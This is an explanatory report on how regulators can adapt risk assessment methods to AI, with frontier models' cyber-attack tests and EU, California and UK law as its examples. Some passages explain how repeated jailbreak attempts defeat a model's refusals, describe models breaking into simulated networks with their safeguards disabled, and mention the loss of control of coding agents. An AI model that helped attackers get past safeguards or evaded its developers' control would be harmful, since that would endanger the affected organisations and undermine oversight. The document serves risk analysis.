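# How regulators can adapt existing risk assessment methods to AI

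## What does a regulator use a risk assessment for?

Risk assessment is the practice of working out how harm could come about, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Nuclear engineers, aircraft makers and banks have done it for decades, usually overseen by a public regulator that requires the assessments or relies on them. The practice is newer in artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and AI companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for companies to assess the large-scale risks of their most advanced AI models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that all three largely leave the method open. A regulator therefore has to decide for itself what a good assessment looks like, which depends on the decision it has to make.

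### From a test result to a risk

An AI model that can find flaws in software is a useful example because public bodies have tested this ability closely. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

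That ability is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. The harm would be the damage, for instance a hospital that cannot open its patient records. A risk scenario is one concrete path from the hazard to the harm. For example, a criminal group gets access to the AI model, uses it to find an unpatched flaw in a regional hospital's server, and locks the records for a week. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that a well-formed scenario states its preconditions and marks the points where a barrier might hold or fail. A risk model is the explicit account of all these steps, with or without numbers. It produces a risk estimate, which consists of a likelihood and a severity, with their uncertainty. Product-safety standards define risk as the combination of likelihood and severity.

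A test score covers only a small part of this, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, criminals try 200 times a year to use the AI model against hospitals. One try in ten gets past the safeguards of the provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market). The AI model then breaks in nine times out of ten, and hospital staff fail to stop three intrusions in ten. The expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 5.4 a year. A better AI model that always breaks in raises this to 6, while hospitals that miss only one intrusion in ten lower it to 1.8. The test score supplies only the 0.9, and in this case another term matters more. A risk estimate also needs a severity, such as days of lost service. Touzet and colleagues make the general point that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and that most published assessments stop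 at those scores.

The other terms, such as the strength of the safeguards that the institute had switched off for its test, are harder to measure than the score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick an AI model into forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A risk model shouldn't use the remaining 8.5% as an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker can try again. If each try were independent, an attacker who made twenty would get through at least once 83% of the time, and real attackers succeed more often because they learn from each failure. Monitoring suspicious accounts reduces their chances, but by an amount that can't be calculated from the refusal rate.

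An attack's success can also depend on the defender. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the AI model a head start. Starks's *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (2026) describes an exercise in which testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA got an initial foothold in both organisations they attacked. The water facility quickly detected and blocked them, while the government organisation failed to act on its own security alerts.

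Attackers also behave in ways that a capability test does not predict. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 British officials saw software makers fixing flaws in record numbers but no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of them used new kinds of weakness. The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Uplift, the amount that an AI model adds to what a person could achieve without it, came here from speed and low cost rather than the top-end skill that Zero Energy tests.

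The same hazard also has uses that reduce harm. Staff at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using AI models to attack a version of their own research platform, and found and fixed a fault that would have let intruders impersonate other users. A regulator who treated the ability itself as the harm could not count this benefit.

### The usual sequence

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lays out the basic order of work that most risk management standards share. In the planning stage, before the assessment itself, the assessor fixes the scope and writes down the risk acceptance criterion, the rule that says when a risk is low enough to go ahead. Next the assessor identifies risks, which for the flaw-finding model means listing who might misuse it and against what. In the analysis stage, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity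 for each scenario, and in the evaluation stage compares those estimates with the criterion. If a risk doesn't meet the criterion, the provider mitigates it, for example through stricter refusals or by limiting access to vetted users, until the remaining risk is acceptable or the provider drops the release.

Regulators also monitor risks throughout this work, because an assessment can go out of date before most public bodies could publish it. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this Anthropic model completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete a second simulation. Within weeks, the institute tested a later version of the model, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

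Identification and analysis are mostly matters of fact. The AI model either can or cannot find a certain class of flaw, and hospitals patch their servers at some real rate, even if nobody knows it well. Evaluation is mostly a value judgement. Further testing cannot settle how many hospital outages a year a society should accept in exchange for the help the same AI model gives defenders, and Touzet and colleagues leave that question to democratic deliberation.

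Planning and analysis also involve value judgements. Whoever sets the scope decides which harms and whose losses count, an analyst has to choose simplifying assumptions, and someone has to decide how much testing is enough. Terminology can further obscure where analysis ends and evaluation begins. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) uses "risk assessment" for identification and analysis alone, while the general standard ISO 31000 also includes evaluation. It helps if a public body states in each document which sense it means, because an affected company can dispute a patching rate with data but has to dispute a choice about tolerable harm by other means.

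### The decisions an assessment has to serve

**Which systems should the regulator look at first?** No regulator can examine every system, so it needs a ranking. The UK's public National Risk Register, for example, places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact. A ranking can be rough, since only the order matters and the regulator can easily revise it. Where no risk estimate exists yet, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, suggest early indicators such as training data, the number of potential users and whether anyone can download the AI model. (Several of them work at the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, but they write in a personal capacity.) The NCSC's observations suggest that these indicators should count heavily.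 A freely downloadable AI model of moderate skill may belong above the safeguarded model that solved Zero Energy, but a ranking by test score alone would reverse that order.

**Which legal class does a system belong to?** The answer is a yes or no, or one of a few levels. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation to sort its automated decision systems into four levels. The lowest requires basic documentation, and the highest adds duties such as outside peer review and a human who can override the system. In the EU, the question may be whether a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, carries "systemic risk" and so attracts extra duties. The answer can depend heavily on the wording of the rules. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns an AI model for protein biology whose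 status is unclear, partly because the European Commission's guidelines use the ability to handle language as a criterion. Even an excellent estimate of the model's biological risk would not by itself resolve that doubt. The paper proposes that the Commission either read "generality" more broadly or change the guidelines.

Regulators need to be careful when they borrow scientific evidence, because scientists and lawmakers can use the same term differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "systemic risks" to mean risks that result from widespread deployment of capable AI across society, while EU law uses the term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

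**Is the provider's own assessment good enough?** A regulator can answer this with a critique that identifies gaps in the assessment and what would fill them. The critique need not include a rival estimate. One early check is whose risk the provider has assessed. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a company could follow it faithfully and still write mainly about risks to itself. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which is closer to what a regulator needs.

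The next step in the critique is to determine whether each test overstates or understates the risk. Mougan and colleagues consider the case of an attacker who uses AI to find unknown flaws in open-source code. In the simplest of their three model evaluations, HonestCyberEval, testers give the AI model the exact sections of code where they have planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. Success is only a weak sign of risk, and justifies a harder and more expensive test. Similarly, the security firm Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the AI model exploited a flaw in a common browser, but the testers had disabled a protective layer that would ordinarily prevent a full takeover.

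Other shortcuts make an AI model look weaker than it is. Claude Mythos Preview kept improving up to the AI Security Institute's limit of 100 million tokens (units of text), so a provider that reports failure under a much lower limit has shown little about what its model can do. A regulator should therefore check whether a reported failure reflects limits on how much work the model could do, and whether a reported success depended on missing defences.

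**Should the regulator order a change or a withdrawal?** For this, the regulator needs a finding that it can defend against a legal challenge from the company. The evidence standard, meaning how strong and well documented the evidence must be before the regulator may act, is therefore higher. The Zero Energy result would not be enough to justify such an order, because it describes an AI model with its safeguards off and the order would concern the version on sale. The regulator would have to show that the public version contributes to harm and that the order would reduce that harm. The second is hard to show if attackers can get much the same help from open models. EU law also requires a measure to be proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim, necessary and not excessive. If stricter refusals would protect the public just as well as a withdrawal would, the regulator has to choose the refusals.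 Courts do give regulators some leeway when a decision rests on a complex technical assessment that a judge could not easily repeat.

**Where should a general threshold lie?** To set one, a regulator needs the risk assessment to produce a number, or at least a test that every company can apply to itself beforehand. According to the *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities once its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. Computation is a crude proxy for hazard, and even more so for risk, but a company can count it. The "Critical" level in OpenAI's internal safety framework is much closer to the hazard that people worry about. One way an AI model can reach that level is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.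 But "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation. A single company can decide internally what they mean, while a regulator would have to defend one interpretation against every company whose model it placed above the threshold.

### Where the regulator stands differently from the provider

Providers have built and published most AI risk assessments so far, and their task is easier than a regulator's because they hold the AI model, its training records and its usage data. A regulator may not see the assessment at all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority, and that 65% expressly do not. Where the state does its own assessments, it does them after release, and the developer has no duty to take part. A regulator's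 one advantage is that it receives incident reports from many sectors about many companies' products, whereas a provider mainly sees reports about its own.

Regulators also have little time. The AI Security Institute needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, then had from 10 to 13 November to test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It published on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. It had a cooperative provider and specialist staff, which many regulators lack.

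A regulator also has to treat like cases alike, whereas a provider judges only its own products and may change its method whenever it finds a better one. So far the institute has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models later. If a regulator restricted one company based on such results, that company would soon object that its competitors had not been examined. Jackson and colleagues observe that without standard methods, regulators are left with qualitative descriptions and competing approaches, which makes equal treatment difficult even for a regulator that receives every assessment it asks for. A regulator may sensibly prefer a coarser method that it can apply in the same way to ten companies over a finer one that only a provider's own engineers could run.

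Finally, a regulator has to give reasons for its decisions. A provider can postpone a release because its staff feel uneasy, without explaining why to anyone. In April the AI Security Institute wrote that it could not "say for sure" whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. That is an acceptable conclusion for a testing body, but a regulator with the same evidence still has to decide whether to intervene. If it does, it has to explain in writing why that much uncertainty justified intervening.

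## What does the law require the assessment to answer?

A regulator that has to give written reasons for acting takes them from its mandate, meaning the tasks, powers and limits the law gives it. The mandate fixes four choices that would otherwise be up to the risk analyst: which harms count, what baseline to compare the risk with, who has to show what, and which powers the regulator can use as a result of the finding. For example, one law can count a week of locked hospital records as harm when another does not, even if both regulators agree on how likely it is.

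### Harm and baseline in the EU's AI Act

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk in the same way as product-safety standards. Under Article 1, as reproduced by ETO Agora, the Act is meant to protect health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. An assessment that measures harm only in deaths and euros therefore misses some of what the Act is meant to protect, although harms to rights may need other methods.

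The definition also does not specify how to combine probability and severity. Suppose an analyst scores severity from 1 to 10 and multiplies it by probability. A harm with a 50% chance and a severity of 2 scores 1, and so does a harm with a 10% chance and a severity of 10. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would rank the rarer but more severe harm higher. They also found no method for calculating risk in either the Act's impact assessment or the Commission's guidelines.

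For general-purpose AI models, the Act uses a narrower term, "systemic risk". The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of foreseeable effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

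The baseline is therefore the frontier of AI development, which keeps moving. In autumn 2026, British officials observed attacks in which criminals used cheap open models. On a strict reading, those attacks do not come from a systemic risk, however much damage they do, because criminals can carry them out with a model well behind the frontier.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* favour the narrow reading. The chapter is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code that providers of general-purpose models can use to show they comply with the Act. The experts wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to state that the duties cover only risks specific to frontier models.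 If the Commission agrees, the legal test will include a comparison with less advanced models.

### Systems that the Act calls high-risk

The Act regulates AI systems separately from the general-purpose models they may contain. For systems, the legislator has in effect assessed the risk of whole categories in advance. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs a third-party check, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses.

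A provider can opt out of the Annex III category if its system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement.
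- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never opt out, so a tool that profiles applicants to rank them is excluded. A tool that converts CVs into one layout has a good case for opting out. For cases in between, the most useful evidence may be how often recruiters depart from the tool's suggestion.

The provider makes this assessment itself, documents it before the product goes on sale, registers the system and hands over the document if an authority asks. Nobody has to approve the opt-out in advance. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose a method or adjust measurable features so that a system lands in a lower class. Official guidance would make this harder, but it is late. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, and the consultation on its draft *Guidelines on the classification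 of high-risk AI systems* ran until 23 July.

Other articles set different tests for the same kind of system. As Gasiola and colleagues explain, Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III if its risk is equal to or greater than that of the uses already listed. A sound ranking could be enough for that. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify, estimate and reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. A ranking cannot show whether it is. For example, proving that a recruitment tool is less risky than a credit-scoring tool does not show whether either meets Article 9.

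Sometimes the law makes most of the risk estimate unnecessary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system intended for another purpose if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Because the legislator has already judged the severity, the regulator has to reproduce the output and test the safeguards, but does not have to estimate how many people the system will hurt.

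### Duties and powers for the most capable models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Providers can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, but according to the Omnibus, this does not give them a presumption of conformity, meaning that they are not legally presumed to comply as they would be under a harmonised standard. A regulator can therefore still examine the quality of a signatory's analysis.

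The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has a sequence of powers over these providers:

- **Information.** Under Article 91 it can request the provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- **Evaluation.** Under Article 92 it can test the model itself, with access to source code if necessary. It may do so if the information it received is insufficient for judging compliance, or in order to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
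- **Measures.** Under Article 93 it can request mitigation if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, where this is "necessary and appropriate".

A report by the UK's AI Security Institute could give the AI Office a reason to investigate, but a request for mitigation must be based on an evaluation under Article 92. Article 93 also lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties for these models, but it does not mention Article 55. If a provider's risk analysis is poor, the AI Office may therefore have to seek a fine or evaluate the model itself, instead of using Article 93 to order a better analysis. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

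The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider or another company in its group developed. The Office can investigate these systems on "reasonable grounds to suspect" non-compliance, inspect premises and order access. It must send the company preliminary findings before deciding that it broke the rules. The Office can therefore supervise both a company's chatbot and the model inside it, but under different legal tests. If an independent software firm builds a product on that model, a national authority usually supervises the product. An assessment should therefore state whether its findings concern the model or a particular system.

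The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now as follows.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's enforcement powers and fines for those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
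| Same duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The AI Office can already enforce risk assessment duties for general-purpose models, while national authorities have a year to prepare their methods for Annex III.

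### The risk analysis in the Code of Practice

The Safety & Security Chapter sets out a procedure for applying Article 55. A provider identifies the systemic risks and writes risk scenarios for each, then analyses the risks under Measures 3.1 to 3.5. The hospital attack example shows what each measure contributes.

Measure 3.1 requires information that does not depend on the model. Suggested sources include incident databases, market analyses of other models, forecasts, and interviews with experts and lay people. Here the provider would look for data on how often criminals attack hospitals and how quickly hospitals notice the attacks.

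Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are at least state of the art. They cover what the model can do, what it tends to do, what its tools and access allow, and what effects it has. Providers must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and use the information from Measure 3.1 to design the evaluations. If incident records showed that most intruders used stolen passwords, a provider that tested only whether the model could find unknown software flaws would have missed the most common method.

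Measure 3.3 requires a risk model that uses state-of-the-art methods, builds on the scenarios and takes account of the information gathered so far. The model connects laboratory results, such as a 90% success rate, to real-world harm, such as the number of hospitals that lose their records.

Measure 3.4 requires the provider to estimate a risk's probability and severity, but leaves the format almost entirely open. The provider may write "moderate", place the risk in a box marked "unlikely" and "high impact", or give a percentage range and a range of damage in euros. If one provider reported "moderate" and another reported a 2–5% chance of €1–5 billion in damage, the AI Office could not tell which risk was larger. The AI Office could reduce this problem by asking every provider what probability and damage its words stand for.

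Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release, through methods such as incident reports, user feedback and analysis of usage records. The provider must also give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The provider normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A regulator can therefore get outside evidence without commissioning every test itself.

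The resulting estimate may still have little influence on the release decision. Under the Code, providers are to define their main acceptance tiers by capability, and adding risk estimates is optional. Providers must take the analysis into account, but a regulator should ask what they would have done differently if the estimate had been ten times higher.

### Who decides what "state of the art" means

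The Code defines the state of the art as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology". Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which methods qualify, how to settle competing claims or when to raise expectations. This gap matters most for risk modelling, which has no standard method. If common practice among providers determined the state of the art, a few companies could make "low", "moderate" and "high" the legal standard by all rating their risks on that scale.

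Eder and colleagues argue that the wider expert community, including academics, civil society and independent specialists, should determine the state of the art. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by one of the organisations behind the memo, distinguishes this from "best practice". A method can become best practice because providers accept it, but it needs outside validation to be state of the art. That validation could come from peer review, independent reproduction or expert elicitation (a structured way to obtain probability estimates from experts).

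Under one proposal, a method would have to meet three criteria. Availability means that providers can adopt the method. Proportionality means that it balances effectiveness and burden well, with greater burdens justified where risks are high or uncertain. Verifiability means that outsiders can check the claims made for it. Anyone could submit evidence for a new method. The AI Office would assess it, with help from the scientific panel where necessary, and announce the result. A register would list the methods that currently qualify.

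This would stop providers from setting their own standard, but the criteria can conflict. A detailed risk model of attacks on hospitals might contain a usable attack plan, so its developers would have good reason to keep parts of it secret. The memo would allow partial disclosure and restricted access to the register, so only a small group could verify such a method. Tests are also easier to verify than risk models. Another laboratory can repeat a hacking test, but repeating a risk model's calculation doesn't show whether its estimate of how often criminals will attack is right.

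Providers could object that a fine should not depend on a standard that changes with each new publication. The register would largely answer this objection if the AI Office gave notice before a new entry took effect. The AI Office's decision would still not be final. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes its guidelines on general-purpose models as non-binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The AI Office therefore needs to record why it considers a method state of the art, in terms a court can follow.

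### Different questions in the United States and the United Kingdom

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

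California's threshold applies to a "single incident," so two hundred separate attacks that each cause $10 million in damage would each fall far short of it, even though they add up to $2 billion. An EU assessor could count the total, since systemic risk concerns harm that spreads at scale. California also requires that a cyberattack lack human oversight, so an assessor has to know how much of the attack the criminals carried out themselves.

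California's baseline also differs from the EU's, where the definition of systemic risk uses other AI models as the main comparison. California's definition leaves out information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model), so a developer can point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a rival's chatbot.

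SB 53 also gives the state less power over the model. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and they must not make false or misleading statements about that risk. The attorney general's office can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the statute does not let it withdraw a model because the risk is too high. An enforcement case therefore mainly requires evidence that the company failed to do or disclose what the law required.

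New York considered a stricter rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state would have needed to estimate the risk and decide what level was reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended version requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and is due to take effect in January 2027.

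The US federal government has been less predictable. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A provider can hardly design an assessment around a test it has not seen, and outsiders cannot check whether the government applies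 the same test to every company.

By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute has published tests but has no power to enforce anything. Experts who worked on the EU's safety chapter praise the institute's recruitment of technical staff but note that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". It depends on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models and cannot order a change. But since it has no law to enforce, it can investigate an ability because it is worrying or poorly understood, without first showing that the ability fits a statutory definition of harm.

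### One model under three mandates

Suppose an AI model can break into a company network such as Zero Energy without human help, and its provider is large enough to fall under both EU and California law. The UK institute assesses what the model can do. It does not have to establish who would attack a hospital or how much damage would follow.

California's attorney general would ask whether the company followed its published framework and told the truth about catastrophic risk. The same test result would matter if the company had told the public that its model could not carry out such an attack. If the company had disclosed the ability accurately and followed its own procedure, a higher success rate would not by itself be a violation.

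The AI Office has to ask whether the model creates a risk specific to frontier capabilities, and whether the provider has assessed and reduced that risk adequately. To answer these questions, it needs to know whether cheaper open models would be just as useful to attackers, how well the safeguards on the public version work, and how many organisations could be harmed at once. To request mitigation, it would also have to carry out its own evaluation and explain why the remaining risk raises a serious and substantiated concern.

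## Which methods from safety engineering can be reused?

The AI Office can't judge a provider's safeguards without knowing how they might fail and what would happen if they did. Safety engineers have worked on the same problem for decades in reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. Most of their older methods trace an accident to a broken part or a person's mistake. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method, also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. This matters for AI because nobody can divide a large AI model into parts with known failure rates.

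### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers use a fault tree to find out how a particular unwanted event could happen. They write the event at the top, list its direct causes below it, and repeat this for each cause until they reach events with a measurable frequency. The levels are connected by "gates", where an OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur together.

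An AI system might sort emergency calls by urgency while a human dispatcher checks its work. The top event is that an urgent call stays in the low-priority queue. This happens only if the AI system wrongly downgrades the call and the dispatcher fails to correct it, so these two events sit under an AND gate. The figures in this example are invented. If the system downgrades 2% of urgent calls and dispatchers miss 10% of those errors, 0.2% of urgent calls stay in the wrong queue (0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002). For a service that receives 50,000 urgent calls a year, that is 100 calls.

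This multiplication works only if the 10% applies to dispatchers reviewing calls that the AI system has already marked as non-urgent. A provider might instead have measured how often dispatchers misjudge calls without the system. After months of mostly good advice, dispatchers may start to defer to the system and miss half of its errors. That would give 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, which is 500 calls a year. The AI system makes as many errors as before, so testing it alone would not reveal the increase.

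The two safeguards can also fail together for other reasons. A caller who whispers, or who speaks little of the local language, may confuse both the software and the dispatcher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A fault tree shows where to look for one, because every AND gate marks safeguards that might fail together, but the analyst has to estimate how strongly their failures are linked. Bayesian networks can represent such dependence directly. A regulator could ask the provider for a trial in which testers slip wrongly downgraded calls into the dispatchers' normal queue and count how many the dispatchers correct.

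An event tree runs in the other direction, starting with one event and branching at each later point where things could go well or badly. In the example, the AI system wrongly downgrades 1,000 urgent calls a year and dispatchers correct 900. Suppose 40 of the remaining 100 callers ring back and get a new assessment, and an ambulance happens to reach half of the other 60 in time. That leaves 30 patients who wait dangerously long. If dispatchers miss half of the errors and the later proportions stay the same, the number rises to 150. The event tree comes closer to measuring severity than the fault tree does, because its branches end in different outcomes for patients.

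### The Reactor Safety Study

Jackson and colleagues describe the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of both event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study team, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, used event trees to lay out accident sequences, such as a broken cooling pipe followed by the success or failure of each emergency system. They used fault trees to calculate the probabilities at the branches from estimates of human error and failure records for parts such as pumps and valves. The team then added up the probabilities of the sequences that ended in a melted core, which came to about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Finally, they estimated how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm. Engineers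 call this combination of methods probabilistic risk assessment.

The study's summary presented the danger to the public as tiny and compared it with the danger from meteorites. Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the study understated both the likelihood and the consequences of a serious accident. In 1978, a review group that the commission had appointed under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the use of fault and event trees and wanted regulators to use them more. But it found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, partly because of sparse data and poor statistics, and the group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. It also found that the study was hard to scrutinise and that the summary did not describe it well. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer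 regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a stuck valve and a series of operator errors. The study had rated small leaks and human error as more important than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on, so its ranking of accident types held up better than its estimate of total risk. A regulator who receives a fault tree for an AI product should likewise trust what it shows about weak points more than the overall probability it gives.

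### Bow-ties, FMEA and HAZOP

A bow-tie diagram joins a simplified fault tree to a simplified event tree. The unwanted event is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Analysts then add barriers that should prevent the event on the left and barriers that should limit the damage on the right. For the emergency service, the dispatcher's check belongs on the left and a routine call back to waiting patients belongs on the right.

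A bow-tie diagram fits on one page, and a regulator can ask who maintains each barrier and what evidence shows that it works. The answers can also be used in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main danger is that barriers drawn separately look independent even when they are not. If the same overworked dispatcher both checks the AI system and calls patients back, one bad shift removes a barrier on each side of the diagram.

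In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists how each part of a system could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have and how anyone would notice. In the emergency service, the speech recogniser might drop words on a noisy line, so that the system never registers that the caller mentioned chest pain. Many users score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. This can misleadingly rank a nuisance with scores of 4, 5 and 5 (total 100) above a potentially fatal failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 (total 40). A regulator who accepts the "severity-first" reading of the AI Act should review the most severe failures first, whatever their total score.

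A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, is a structured way of asking how a process could depart from its design. A team combines each step with guide words such as "no", "late" and "other than". Suppose the dispatcher is meant to see the priority of a call within five seconds. With "no", the priority never appears. With "late", it appears after the dispatcher has already chosen. With "other than", the screen shows the priority of the previous call. The team can find all three problems before anyone has recorded an incident.

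In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), machine-learning practitioners gave their first impressions of FMEA and STPA. They welcomed a systematic procedure for social and ethical risks, but the study also found that both methods have limits where harm depends heavily on context. For example, a speech recogniser that drops words is a nuisance in a dictation app but dangerous in an emergency service, and an FMEA of the recogniser alone would not reveal this difference.

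These methods work less well for general-purpose AI models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) looked for a way to analyse how an AI company could lose control of AI agents that write the company's code. It set aside fault trees, event trees and bow-ties because they trace harm to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. It rejected FMEA because it lists the failures of individual parts, and HAZOP because it needs a well-defined process with a clear design intent. A general-purpose model has no single intended use against which a HAZOP team could check for deviations.

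The objection is weaker for a specific misuse scenario. In the hospital attack, the criminals have to get access to the AI model, break in and avoid detection. An analyst can draw those steps as a tree even though the model is opaque. Carlucci and colleagues accept that analysts can quantify the risk of such cyberattacks, because analysts have decades of records about how attackers work. There are no comparable records for a catastrophic loss of control, because it has never happened.

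### STPA and the 2026 test incidents

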